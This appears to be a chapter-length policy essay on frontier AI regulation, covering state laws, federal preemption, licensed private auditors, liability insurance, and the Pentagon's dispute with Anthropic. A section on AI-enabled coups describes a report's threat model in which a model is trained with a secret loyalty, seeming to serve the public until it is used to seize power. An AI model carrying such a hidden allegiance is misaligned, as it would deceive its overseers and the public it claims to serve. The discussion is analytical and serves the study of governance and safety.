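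### Officials who know less than developers

Officials know much less about frontier models than developers do, so officials could ban harmless work, or approve a dangerous model because they didn't understand the test results.

Developers don't fully understand their own models either, which partly answers the objection that officials know too little to regulate them. If dangerous abilities can appear unexpectedly, an official who demands tests may be asking for information the company doesn't yet have. Officials also lack knowledge partly because companies keep information secret, and compulsory disclosure reduces that problem even if nobody in government knows how to train a model.

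Government officials still need the expertise to understand the reports. California sends them to its Office of Emergency Services, which mostly deals with disasters such as wildfires and earthquakes. New York chose its financial regulator. Neither agency is an obvious home for AI expertise, though New York's law creates a dedicated office. The federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation has more relevant experience, because developers let it test their models for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks under voluntary agreements. A House discussion draft from June 2026 would have given the center $300 million over three years. The government can hire some of the experts it lacks, but it has to compete with the developers for them.

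### Rules that go out of date

Rules that prescribe a technique become outdated fastest. For example, a law requiring developers to remove certain biology papers from their training data might become useless as soon as a model could infer the missing information, and it might discourage developers from trying a better method.

Legislators can instead require a process. The developer would have to test its model for dangerous biological knowledge, record the results and decide what to do about them, using the best methods available at the time. The state AI laws mostly work this way, as does HIPAA's Security Rule. But a company can follow a process carefully and still make a bad decision.

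A rule can also specify the required outcome. It might forbid the release of a model that helps an untrained person make a biological weapon, and let the developer decide how to prevent this. Such a rule is harder to satisfy with paperwork, but it needs a reliable test. Without one, the regulator might discover a violation only after someone had used the model to cause harm. Process rules are probably the better choice until a good test exists, and outcome rules after that.

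The definitions of who is covered can also become outdated if developers learn to train dangerous models with fewer operations. SB 53 requires California's Department of Technology to recommend updates to the law's definitions every year, starting by January 1, 2027, but the legislature would still have to adopt them. The EU is more flexible because the Commission can designate a model that falls below the threshold.

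Lawmakers can also move too early. The EU set dates for its rules on high-risk uses of AI, such as hiring, before companies had the technical standards they needed to comply. The European Commission then proposed delaying those rules by up to 16 months. The delay spared companies from guessing at the requirements, but it left people without the rules' protections for longer.

### Capture and the cost of compliance

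Regulatory capture happens when an agency starts to serve the companies it supervises. Frontier AI seems especially vulnerable, because there are few developers, they are very rich, and officials depend on them for information. Even without capture, large developers might welcome rules that their smaller rivals can't afford. If compliance cost every company $10 million a year, a developer with $500 million in annual revenue would spend 2% of it on compliance, while one with $20 billion would spend 0.05%.

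Trump has made the opposite argument. When several AI leaders called for a slower pace in September, he asked when the leaders of an industry had ever called for regulation that would drive them "into oblivion and bankruptcy." Someone worried about regulatory capture would answer that the AI leaders expect the rules to hurt their competitors more.

The state laws reduce the cost to small companies by exempting them from most duties. A developer with less than $500 million in revenue has to report critical incidents and publish basic information about a new model, but it doesn't need a published safety framework or, in Illinois, an annual audit. New York and Illinois also charge large developers for the cost of running their programs. The drawback is that a small company could train a dangerous model. California's legislators acknowledged this in SB 53 and said they might need another law.

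Capture is harder to rule out. Legislators cut the maximum fines by 90% in both California and New York, and New York also dropped its ban on releasing dangerous models. Governor Kathy Hochul said the original New York bill imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity," which is a reasonable complaint about a law with large penalties. The changes are what one would expect if the developers had a lot of influence, though they don't prove that lobbyists wrote the final versions. Pritzker told reporters that many in Congress and the White House were "captive to special interests," according to the Daily Herald.

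Supporters of regulation can reply that self-regulation already gives companies the control they would hope to gain through capture. This reply is good but incomplete, because a captured regulator can be worse than none if its approval protects a developer from lawsuits, or if a weak national rule overrides stronger local ones. The state laws avoid the first danger by leaving people's rights under other laws intact, but avoiding the second depends on Congress.

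### Developers beyond the border

A law also has limited reach. The RAISE Act applies only to models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in New York. A developer abroad could ignore it and still affect New Yorkers, for instance if its AI agents attacked a bank in Manhattan.

Governments can regulate foreign developers partly by controlling access to their markets. The EU's AI rules apply to American developers that offer their models in Europe, wherever they trained them. This approach works well against companies that need European revenue but does little against those that don't. And no government can recall every copy of a model once anyone can download its weights.

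The border problem is therefore a stronger objection to relying on one state than to a national law. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI are all American companies, so Congress could bind many of the leading developers without another country's help. Governments can also reduce the burden of overlapping rules by recognizing each other's rules. A separate Illinois bill, for example, would let some developers meet part of its requirements by agreeing to follow the EU's safety rules.

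### The fight over state laws

Preemption means that a federal law overrides state law on the same subject. Supporters argue that a developer can't sensibly train a different model for each state, and that 50 sets of rules would slow American companies down. This is a serious concern for the future, but the three state laws on frontier models impose little such burden so far, because they use nearly the same definitions and thresholds. A developer that reports incidents within 72 hours will usually meet California's 15-day deadline too.

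Congress rejected a broad version of preemption in 2025, when the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a provision from a Republican budget bill that would have blocked state AI laws for 10 years. Trump then tried to act without Congress through Executive Order 14365, issued in December 2025. The order told the Commerce Department to identify "onerous" state AI laws within 90 days and to withhold some of the money in a $42.5 billion broadband program from states that have them. It also created a task force at the Justice Department to challenge such laws.

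The order could direct federal agencies but not repeal state laws, and it didn't stop states from passing new ones. Hochul signed the RAISE Act that month despite the threat to broadband funds, Government Technology reported, and Illinois passed its law the following summer. The Justice Department set up the task force in January 2026, but by May the Commerce Department's list was overdue. Plans for the Federal Trade Commission and the Federal Communications Commission to challenge state rules had also stalled, according to the National Law Review.

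In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, proposed a compromise with defenders of state regulation. For three years, their discussion draft would have barred states from regulating how companies build AI, but not how people use it. In return, large frontier developers would have had to publish safety frameworks and hire licensed auditors every six months. The maximum fine would have been $1 million per violation per day. The draft used the same figures for casualties, property damage and company revenue as the state laws it would probably have suspended.

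This was a much better offer than the 10-year ban, because the public would have gained stronger federal rules in exchange for weaker state ones. But the federal audits and disclosure rules would have expired with the freeze after three years unless Congress renewed them. Obernolte and Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act the next month, and by early December Trahan was revising it to preserve stricter state laws.

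Her revision would make the federal rules a floor that states could exceed, as they can with HIPAA's Privacy Rule. Illinois could then keep its annual audits even if Congress later weakened the federal ones. If Congress made the federal rules a ceiling instead, developers would have the single national standard they want and would need to persuade only one legislature to relax it.

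## The case for private auditors licensed by government

The government can make every developer accept oversight, but it has trouble hiring people who understand frontier models. Private companies can pay those people, but voters can't remove a company that accepts too much risk on the public's behalf. Supporters of licensed private auditing therefore want the government to decide what developers must achieve, and to license private organizations to work out how to make them achieve it.

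### Regulatory markets

Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar at Johns Hopkins University, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, first proposed this arrangement for AI in 2019. Clark has an interest in the design because his company would be among those supervised. Hadfield and Clark argue in *Regulatory Markets* (2026) that government regulation has a "technical deficit." Legislatures and agencies work mainly through written rules, and they can't turn a broad goal into technical requirements as fast as AI changes. Most governments have therefore left the details to industry standards bodies. That creates a "democratic deficit," because private experts make choices that should belong to people who answer to the public.

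Bias is one of their examples. In 2021 the International Organization for Standardization published a report that included statistical measures of bias in AI systems. An engineer can use these to find out whether a hiring program rejects more women than men, but deciding whether the difference is unjustified takes legal and moral judgment. Elsewhere in the economy, judges, juries and specialized regulators make that decision.

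In a regulatory market, a developer must buy supervision from a private regulator, which can be a company or a nonprofit. The private regulator writes detailed requirements, monitors the developer and can impose penalties. The government sets the required outcomes, licenses the private regulators and checks their results. Most American bills call the private body an independent verification organization (IVO) and give it a narrower job, mainly auditing.

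An outcome can be a general principle or a number. For self-driving cars, the government might set a maximum accident rate. One private regulator might search driving data for dangerous habits, while another might find a cheaper method that works equally well. Car companies could choose between them on price and convenience. In theory they couldn't choose a regulator for its leniency, because a regulator would lose its license if its clients' cars crashed too often.

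China already sets numerical outcomes for chatbots. Under a standard from a state-authorized body, a chatbot must refuse at least 95% of a sample of questions it should refuse, and no more than 5% of a sample it should answer. Hadfield and Clark note that it is unknown how this affects the quality and cost of chatbots. But the standard is some evidence that a government can produce technical rules quickly when it wants to.

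Hadfield and Clark propose private regulators mainly to attract investment. A government engineer who invents a better safety test earns the same salary, while a company that invents one could sell it to every developer. They hope this would draw money and talented engineers, including some who now build AI, into supervising it.

The market could also cross borders. Several countries could license the same private regulator, each checking first that it meets the country's own goals, so a developer might satisfy all of them with one set of tests. The countries would not have to agree on a common rule. Hadfield and Clark think such an agreement is unlikely between the United States and China.

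### Granting and withdrawing a license

Hadfield and Clark explain how licensing might address the risk that a frontier model helps someone make a biological weapon. The government would announce when it expected to license testing companies and the date by which every frontier developer had to hire one. The companies would specialize in red teaming, or attacking a model to find its weaknesses.

A group of experts would then judge the testing companies that applied. Each would have to show that its methods justify "high confidence" that the best available attacks can't get the model to help terrorists make certain toxins. The experts would decide what counts as high confidence, and could replace the general principle with precise measurements as they learned more. They would also keep evaluating the companies they had licensed.

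If a private regulator's work fell short, the government could attach conditions to its license, suspend it or revoke it. That threat is believable only if developers can switch to another regulator fairly easily. Otherwise, officials might keep a bad regulator because revoking its license would leave several developers without one. Hadfield and Clark suggest that the government might have to limit each regulator's share of the market.

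The toxin example is much harder than the self-driving one. Cars have enough accidents for officials to compare regulators' records, but officials can't wait for a series of biological attacks to find out which testing company was careless. The government would have to recruit experts who could judge the quality of the tests.

Weil, the Houston law professor, considers this a serious flaw. He argues that if the government could reliably assemble a body expert enough to second-guess private auditors and independent enough to resist powerful companies, it would have much less reason to hire the auditors. Hadfield and Clark accept that the state would still need more technical staff, but think the arrangement could reduce the problem. Their case is reasonable, because reviewing a test usually takes fewer people than designing one and running it on every model.

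### A market with very few customers

Hadfield and Clark also expect the government's job to become easier because it would have fewer organizations to supervise. In their example, officials might supervise five or ten private regulators instead of 1,000 AI companies. But frontier AI has far fewer than 1,000 companies, and with five leading developers, ten private regulators would outnumber the companies they supervised.

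A small market also makes each client very valuable. If three private regulators shared five developers, at least one would have only one client. It could lose all its frontier business by giving that client an unfavorable assessment. Hadfield and Clark recognize that competition would be hard to sustain with only two or three developers. A private regulator could protect itself by also working for banks or hospitals that use AI, though it would then need expertise in those fields.

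Hadfield and Clark also acknowledge that a private regulator might help its clients cheat, and they cite two failures of government oversight. Before the 2008 financial crisis, credit-rating agencies had no formal government supervision and were protected from liability for their mistakes. Before two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed, the Federal Aviation Administration relied heavily on Boeing to certify its own work and spent too little on checking it, despite repeated warnings from government inspectors. Hadfield and Clark conclude that a regulatory market works only if the government is willing to pay for oversight and to punish private regulators. They suggest that competitors could help by reporting each other's cheating.

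Changing who funds evaluators can also reduce the pressure. In June 2026, Anthropic proposed that the government fund independent evaluators or arrange for developers to pool their payments, so that no evaluator would depend on one developer. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026) describes the proposal, which would also let evaluators publish their concerns as long as they didn't reveal confidential information. Pooled funding would help most if someone other than the developer also chose the evaluator.

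Politicians could also interfere too much. Hadfield and Clark warn that legislators might start writing the technical details themselves after a serious accident. Private regulators that expected this would have less reason to spend years developing their own methods.

### Private governance and California's SB 813

According to Weil, the AI policy writer Dean Ball supports a similar system, which he calls "private governance" and compares to bank supervision. Bank supervisors see confidential records and can keep asking questions, so the comparison suggests closer oversight than an annual audit would provide. The nonprofit Fathom turned Ball's idea into model legislation and then sponsored SB 813, a California bill by state Senator Jerry McNerney.

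The bill's March 2025 version offered AI companies broad protection from lawsuits if they volunteered for certification. The attorney general would approve private certifiers, and people hurt by a certified AI product could win damages only for intentional misconduct. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025) called this "near total immunity." It gave the example of a company that noticed serious safety problems in certified self-driving software but put the cars on the road anyway. If one of the cars killed a pedestrian, the family could not sue the company or the software's developer.

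Legal immunity can make products less safe even if the certifier is honest. Weil points out that a developer shielded from lawsuits has a reason to take only the precautions that earn the certificate.

The certifiers would also have competed for developers' business, which the Judiciary Committee feared could create "a race to the bottom." Applicants would have audited their own independence from the industry. Fathom, the bill's sponsor, expected to be one of only a handful of organizations to qualify, so it stood to gain customers from the bill.

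McNerney agreed to weaken the shield. Under the next version, a court would presume that the developer of a certified product had taken reasonable care, but the injured person could overcome that presumption with evidence (California Senate Appropriations Committee, *SB 813 (McNerney)*, 2025). Only developers would benefit from the presumption, so the pedestrian's family could have sued the company that ran the cars.

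The California Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 813* (2026) lists no protection from lawsuits among the provisions of the January 2026 version. TechNet, a technology trade group that had opposed SB 813 from the beginning, now complained that the bill "lacks clear incentives." The complaint was reasonable, because without legal protection or a requirement to take part, a developer had little reason to pay for certification unless its customers asked for it.

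By the summer, McNerney wanted a seven-member state commission to publish a minimum standard and a more demanding "advanced" one. The California Chamber of Commerce objected that seven people couldn't know enough about medicine, finance, transportation and every other field that uses AI. The legislature dropped the commission and both standards. Governor Gavin Newsom signed the rest of the bill on September 9, 2026, although Weil had written in late July that it had failed.

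Under the enacted text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), the state's Government Operations Agency has until January 1, 2028, to decide how auditors can qualify as IVOs and how they can lose that status. The rules for losing it must take into account problems such as misleading reports, conflicts of interest and lapses in cybersecurity. An IVO can accept payment at reasonable market rates from the company it assesses, but the payment can't depend on the result. Each IVO must report to the state every year on its methods and any relevant changes in its funding.

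No company has to hire an IVO. If someone sues over harm from an AI system, the fact that it was audited under the law's standards is "relevant to, but not conclusive of," the case. A developer can use a good audit in its defense, and the injured person can argue that the audit missed the problem.

SB 813 now has little in common with Hadfield and Clark's regulatory market. California will approve auditors, but the law doesn't set an outcome for AI systems to achieve or make developers buy supervision. It mainly creates a list of qualified auditors, and the legislature could later require developers to use them.

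### A registry, a pilot and a health-care precedent

SB 813's companion, AB 1405, became law on the same day. According to MLex (2026), it creates a state registry for AI auditors and sets standards for their independence, transparency and integrity. MLex expects further auditing rules to build on the two laws. State officials estimated that an earlier version of the registry would cost $5 million to $10 million a year, according to the California Senate Appropriations Committee's *AB 1405 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2025).

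California tried to require audits before it had rules for auditors. An earlier version of SB 53, its frontier AI law, would have made large developers hire an independent auditor every year, but the final version did not. The Assembly committee found that, as of July 2026, no bill requiring AI audits had become law in the state. Business groups had argued that the AI auditing profession was "virtually non-existent," with no established procedures or rules of conduct. The new laws address that objection, but auditors also need clients to gain experience, and a voluntary system may not bring them many.

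Connecticut had already enacted a law based on a similar idea that spring when Sen. Jerry McNerney's office described SB 813 as the first law of its kind in the country, in *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*. Connecticut's law creates a multiyear pilot in which the state's consumer-protection department may approve up to five IVOs. According to Weil, their certification would help a company in court without completely shielding it from liability.

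Connecticut's pilot could show whether companies will submit to outside checks in return for a limited legal benefit. It will be harder to tell whether those checks make AI safer, because careful companies may be the most likely to apply.

Private testing of medical AI was proposed earlier, in a plan the medical journal JAMA published in December 2023. It came from people associated with the Coalition for Health AI, a nonprofit group of health systems and technology companies, and called for a national network of "assurance laboratories" to test medical AI and monitor how well it worked. Officials from the Food and Drug Administration and HHS helped write the plan, so the idea began with some federal support.

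Some Republicans in Congress objected that large health systems and technology companies could end up judging their smaller competitors' products. In 2025, HHS under the Trump administration distanced itself from the coalition, which instead worked with the Joint Commission, the hospital accreditor, on guidance for how hospitals choose and manage AI tools.

### The FRONTIER Act

The FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) would go much further than the state schemes by making licensed auditing compulsory. According to Weil, the largest frontier developers would have to hire licensed IVOs to examine their risk management and report to federal overseers.

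Its predecessor, the June 2026 discussion draft, explained the licensing system in detail. The federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation would set the auditors' qualifications and conflict-of-interest rules. Developers would have to give the auditors unredacted documents and access to staff. The center would receive the audit results, refer suspected violations to the attorney general and publish summaries of the findings. It could also suspend or revoke an auditor's license.

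Under the draft, auditors would have had a broader job than they do in Illinois, because they would also have assessed whether a developer's safety framework was adequate. But auditors could disagree about what "adequate" means, and a developer would have a reason to choose the least demanding one. In a regulatory market, the government would have to settle what counts as adequate by defining the outcome.

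The Commerce Secretary's emergency power under the FRONTIER Act could make the audits much more useful. Under the White House accord, a developer's board can ignore an auditor's warning, but the Secretary could respond to the same warning by stopping the work. The Secretary would still have to trust the audit enough to act on it, perhaps within days and over the developer's objections.

In June 2026, Dario Amodei of Anthropic proposed an even stricter approach. Qualified outsiders would test powerful models for risks involving cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research, whether or not officials already suspected an imminent disaster. The government would block or reverse the release of any model that failed to meet high safety standards.

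If Trahan's revision of the FRONTIER Act preserved stricter state laws and kept the draft's requirement for two audits a year, a developer could face three audits a year, including the one in Illinois. Federal and state governments could limit duplication by accepting one another's audits. SB 813 already requires California's agency to accept work done to meet similar requirements where practicable.

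### Compulsory liability insurance

Weil would have insurers check developers. A frontier developer would have to buy insurance for harm it causes to other people, much as car owners must in nearly every American state. The insurer could hire the same specialists as an IVO, but it would have to pay if it underestimated the danger.

The policy would cover the developer as a whole, so it could include accidents during testing, such as the Hugging Face break-in. Insurers would review the price every year and whenever the developer did something much riskier, such as starting a new frontier training run or letting anyone download a model's weights. They could charge more if a model was hard to evaluate, which would give the developer a financial reason to be open with them.

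| | Regulatory market | SB 813 | FRONTIER Act | Compulsory insurance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do developers have to take part? | Yes | No | The largest ones do | Yes |
| What does the government decide? | The outcomes and who gets a license | Who qualifies as an IVO | Developers' duties and who gets a license | The minimum coverage and whether insurers are financially sound |
| What can a careless checker lose? | Its license | Its IVO status | Its license, under the June draft | The cost of claims, up to what it can pay |

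Weil argues that the government wouldn't need to judge which models are safe, because it would only set the minimum coverage and regulate the insurers. This is an advantage over licensing auditors, but officials would still need some idea of how much damage a developer could cause to choose a sensible minimum. If they set it too high, insurers might refuse to offer coverage at any price and in effect decide who could develop frontier AI. Weil accepts that some developers would have to slow down or change direction because they couldn't afford the premium, and considers this a sign that the system is working.

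Insurance works best for harm that insurers can afford to cover. The AI agent in the earlier example had a 1% chance of causing outsiders $1.8 billion in losses. If the developer were liable for all of those losses, a well-funded insurer would expect to pay $18 million on average, so it would have a strong reason to insist on the $3 million safeguard that the buyer wouldn't pay for.

Suppose there is a 0.1% chance that a developer causes $1 trillion in harm. The expected harm is $1 billion. An insurer with $10 billion in capital can't pay more than that, so it expects to pay only $10 million. If a $100 million safeguard would remove the danger, society would gain $900 million by installing it. The insurer would save only $10 million, so it wouldn't offer a premium discount large enough to cover the safeguard's cost.

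Weil acknowledges that no group of private insurers could come close to paying for a catastrophe on the scale of COVID-19, which cost the United States an estimated $16 trillion. For the largest risks, he would require insurers to disclose their assessments and hold them liable for false ones. He would also make every frontier developer pay part of the cost if one of them caused a catastrophe, as American nuclear operators must after a reactor accident.

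Sharing the cost would help, but it might not be enough. If five developers each had to contribute up to $50 billion, they and the insurer, with its $10 billion, could pay up to $260 billion. The expected payment would rise from $10 million to $260 million, still only about a quarter of the expected harm. Each developer would also have a reason to care about the others' safety, because it could lose up to $50 billion if one of them caused harm. A government fund could compensate more victims, but it wouldn't make developers more careful unless they had to pay into it according to the risks they took.

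Weil also wants courts to award punitive damages after near misses, so that developers pay for risking a catastrophe even if none occurs. A court would have to estimate how likely the catastrophe had been and how much damage it would have done. The developer's experts would probably dispute both estimates.

Weil argues that ordinary insurance would still reduce catastrophic risks, because many of the same precautions prevent large and small accidents. Better containment, for instance, could stop an agent from breaking into one company or from causing much greater damage. The argument is less convincing for biological weapons, because an insurer might learn which safeguards work from many small cyberattacks but see no attempts to make a weapon before one succeeds. Weil would keep public oversight for risks that the premium doesn't reflect, so the government would still need experts who could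 recognize them.

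## The case that government control is itself the danger

A government that can stop a dangerous AI project can also stop a political opponent's project. Some people who take the risks of frontier AI seriously therefore fear the state more than they fear the developers. They argue that rulers have always depended on soldiers, police and officials who could refuse an order, and that AI may soon do their work. A government that can license, inspect or requisition AI might then escape the checks on its power.

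### People who can refuse

On December 3, 2024, President Yoon Suk Yeol of South Korea declared martial law and sent troops to the National Assembly. He couldn't get enough people to enforce his orders, and legislators got into the building and voted within hours to end martial law. When the Constitutional Court removed Yoon from office the following April, it gave some of the credit for the quick vote to soldiers and police who had carried out their orders half-heartedly.

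Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar apply this point to AI in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report for the research organization Forethought. If AI systems can fight, police a city and run a ministry, a small group needs far fewer human accomplices to seize power or to keep it illegally. A head of state could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that obey only him. Someone with access to a model's training could give it a secret loyalty, so that it appeared to work for the public until it was needed for a coup. A small group could also keep the best models to itself and use them to out-plan and out-hack everyone else.

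An illegal plan is safer for the plotters when it needs fewer people. Suppose a plan needs 500 people, and each has a 1% chance of exposing it. If they decide independently, the chance that nobody talks is 0.99^500, or about 0.7%. If AI cuts the number to 20, the chance rises to 0.99^20, or about 82%. Real people don't decide independently, since one refusal can encourage others and fear can silence everyone at once, but a smaller group is still less likely to expose the plan.

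A developer could, however, train an AI system to refuse unlawful orders, and it might then be a better check than a frightened conscript. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar recommend that military AI follow the law and that no single official control too much of it. So it matters a lot who decides what a model will refuse.

The coup argument is mostly about future AI, but surveillance is a more immediate worry because it doesn't require robots. Justice Samuel Alito wrote in *United States v. Jones* (2012) that before computers, the greatest protections of privacy were practical. Following someone was expensive. *Tiny Constables and the Cost of Surveillance* (2014), by Kevin Bankston and Ashkan Soltani, estimates that secretly following a car costs about $275 an hour with a team of officers and about 36 cents an hour with a GPS tracker left on it for four weeks.

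Tracking became cheap, but the police still had more records than they could study. An AI model can read all of them, connect a person's movements with their messages and purchases, and do the same for millions of other people. It also doesn't pass information to journalists unless someone has given it the means and a reason to.

### Regulator, customer and user

A government that regulates AI could refuse a developer a license because its chief executive supported the other party. A government that buys AI could threaten to cancel a developer's contracts unless the developer removed a safeguard. A government that uses AI could buy a model properly and then use it against its own citizens. Only the first of these abuses requires a regulatory system, so people who oppose regulation because they fear surveillance have to explain how regulation would make surveillance easier.

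These abuses can overlap. The Pentagon, as a customer, wanted fewer restrictions on its use of Anthropic's product. The dispute that followed ended with the government trying to cut Anthropic off from much of its market.

### The two uses Anthropic refused

American intelligence and defense agencies have used Claude, Anthropic's AI model, since 2024. The terms for the Pentagon always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). They allowed many other uses, including offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence. The Pentagon gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting and, in July 2025, an agreement worth up to $200 million.

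That fall the Pentagon told Anthropic to drop its restrictions and accept "all lawful uses." Anthropic dropped most of them but kept the two on lethal autonomous warfare and surveillance. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude couldn't yet carry out such warfare reliably, and that AI makes possible kinds of surveillance that existing law wasn't written to address. Better engineering could remove the objection about reliability, but it would make the gaps in surveillance law more serious.

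On January 9, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" term in every Pentagon contract for AI services. On February 24 he met Amodei and gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it refused, he said, he would designate it a supply-chain risk and keep it from working with the Pentagon, other agencies or the Pentagon's partners. He said he might instead use the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the government direct private production for national defense, to make Anthropic supply Claude without the restrictions. In making both threats, Hegseth treated Claude as too dangerous to use but also too important to do without.

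Amodei publicly refused on February 26, having offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. The next day, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology and threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if the company was unhelpful during the changeover. Hegseth announced the designation about an hour later. He also declared that no company doing business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity" with Anthropic. Read literally, that would have stopped a firm that made army boots from using Claude to do its accounts. Huamani (2026) reported in *Judge: Pentagon punished Anthropic for ‘arrogance,’ and that’s illegal* that OpenAI reached its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours.

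The formal designations followed on March 3, under two procurement statutes, but negotiations continued. On March 4 Emil Michael, the under secretary who had written the Pentagon's risk memo, emailed Amodei about new contract language and told him "we are very close here."

### The government's case

The government's main argument is that elected authorities, not vendors, should decide how the country fights. Voters choose the president, and Congress controls the military's money and can change the law, but nobody elected Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to seize a veto over military operations. Joel Thayer, a senior fellow at the America First Policy Institute (AFPI), a think tank aligned with Trump, made the point more carefully. He said that a company may criticize the government and decline its business, but can't expect to become embedded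 in military systems "while reserving a private veto over lawful operations."

This is a good argument even for someone who likes Anthropic's two restrictions. The same principle would protect another company that refused to let its model help defend an ally its chief executive disliked. If executives can block lawful operations on grounds of conscience, military policy depends on who happens to run a handful of companies.

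The Pentagon also had a practical worry. Michael said that at a December 2025 meeting, Anthropic's leaders told the Pentagon it would have to call them in real time to get an exception to one of the restrictions. An officer facing an incoming attack can't wait for a company to approve an exception. In his memo, Michael added that Anthropic might disable the model or change its behavior during an operation.

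Huamani reported that government lawyers also argued that a model is too large and opaque for the Pentagon to inspect as it would a piece of hardware. Two of the three appeals judges found this persuasive at the hearing in May. Judge Neomi Rao called the technology "a fundamental black box," according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. A buyer that can't check a product thoroughly has to trust the seller, and the Pentagon said it no longer trusted Anthropic.

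Michael still defended the designation on November 20, the day after Anthropic's shares began trading. In a CNBC interview quoted in Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), he said the company's terms forbade battlefield management and weapons development. He asked who was in the Pentagon's supply chain "besides weapons developers." A missile maker that can't use Claude on missiles has good reason to choose another model. But Michael described much broader restrictions than those in the court record, which shows that Anthropic had given up all but two.

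The case for letting the Pentagon choose another supplier is very strong, and Anthropic never disputed it. Punishing Anthropic's dealings with everyone else is much harder to justify, because a military that has stopped using Claude no longer has to worry about a veto, even if the company that supplies its boots still uses Claude.

### Two courts and two answers

Anthropic sued in two courts on March 9, and they reached opposite results.

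| | District court in San Francisco | Appeals court in Washington (D.C. Circuit) |
|---|---|---|
| Which law did the Pentagon use? | Section 3252, a defense procurement law | The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Who is a supply-chain risk? | An "adversary" who may sabotage or subvert a system | "Any person" who may sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a product |
| What did the court do at first? | Blocked the measures on March 26 | Refused on April 8 to suspend the designation |
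| What did it decide? | Unlawful (August 27) | Lawful, by 2 to 1 (September 25) |
| Did the Pentagon retaliate for speech? | Yes | No |

In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin found that the Pentagon had violated Anthropic's rights to free speech and a hearing, as well as Section 3252. The official justification was a four-page memo written after Trump and Hegseth had posted about Anthropic. It said that the risk Anthropic posed had grown partly because the company was behaving in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press." The Pentagon no longer claimed that Anthropic could remotely switch off a deployed model, and the evidence showed that Anthropic could neither do that nor see what the military typed into Claude.

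Lin also thought the government's conduct was inconsistent with a real fear of sabotage. In April, White House officials discussed working with Anthropic on Mythos, its new model for finding software flaws, and news reports said the National Security Agency had begun using it. Michael has called Mythos "a separate national security moment." That may explain why the government wanted the model, but it's odd to seek one from a company suspected of sabotage.

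The D.C. Circuit was interpreting a broader statute. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* explains that Judge Gregory Katsas read "manipulate" to cover training a model not to perform certain tasks, whatever the supplier's motive. The majority accepted that Anthropic might have "noble intentions," according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). The majority found that the Pentagon had acted because Anthropic refused a contract term rather than because of its public statements. Anthropic had campaigned for AI safety for years without retaliation.

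The two courts' findings on motive conflict less than they seem to. Anthropic's refusal of a contract term explains why the Pentagon removed Claude from its own systems, which is roughly what the D.C. Circuit upheld. It doesn't explain an order to every federal agency, or a ban on commercial dealings unrelated to the military. Lin treated those measures as a government punishing a critic, not a customer ending a contract.

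But the D.C. Circuit's reading of the statute matters beyond this contract. A model could take the place of a soldier who refuses an order only if its training led it to refuse, and under the ruling that training can itself make the developer a supply-chain risk. Katsas wrote that the Pentagon reasonably feared Claude might not perform functions that "the Department deems contractually authorized and necessary," which leaves the department to judge what is authorized. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson warned in dissent that the government could now designate any contractor that enforced restrictions officials disliked, even lawful ones applied in good faith. National Law Review added that a software company able to cut off a customer for not paying might also qualify as a risk.

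The Pentagon's spokesman, Sean Parnell, said on September 25 that the ruling "completely validates" its position. The label still stands for Pentagon work, but the ruling doesn't bar other agencies from using Claude. On October 13 Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the panel had turned a law aimed at hostile foreign actors into one that presumptively covers every government contractor (The Vanguard USA, *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*). The administration opposed the request on November 18, arguing that the case raised no broadly significant legal questions (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the court to grant a rehearing because it has reversed pro-executive rulings in three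 major cases since 2018.

It's hard to say how much damage the government did. More than 100 business customers contacted Anthropic with worries, and the company told Lin that the full measures could cost it billions of dollars in 2026. Yet investors valued it at almost $2 trillion in November. Lin's injunction had blocked the widest measures within a month, so Anthropic's later success doesn't show that the measures were harmless. A smaller developer might not have had the money or the nerve to fight in two courts.

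### Why a company's refusal isn't enough

The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, joined a brief supporting Anthropic in the D.C. Circuit, but it disagrees with both sides about who should set the limits. It wants Congress to restrict government surveillance because it thinks people's privacy shouldn't depend on a few executives' willingness to say no.

The dispute supports this view. Hegseth told Amodei that the Pentagon had many other vendors that had never raised such concerns, and it had a deal with one of them the same day it punished Anthropic. A company's refusal doesn't protect anyone from surveillance if a competitor does the work instead. Lin also found that Anthropic's restrictions on the Pentagon were "purely contractual," because the company had no technical means of enforcing them and couldn't see whether the Pentagon was obeying. Companies also change their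 minds, as Anthropic did when it dropped its pledge to pause development in the same month that it held out against Hegseth.

A statute would bind the Pentagon whichever model it bought. It would also largely answer the government's complaint about unelected executives setting limits, because elected legislators would set them instead. If Congress banned the use of AI to compile profiles of Americans without a warrant, "all lawful uses" would no longer include it, and Anthropic could sign the contract with much less to worry about.

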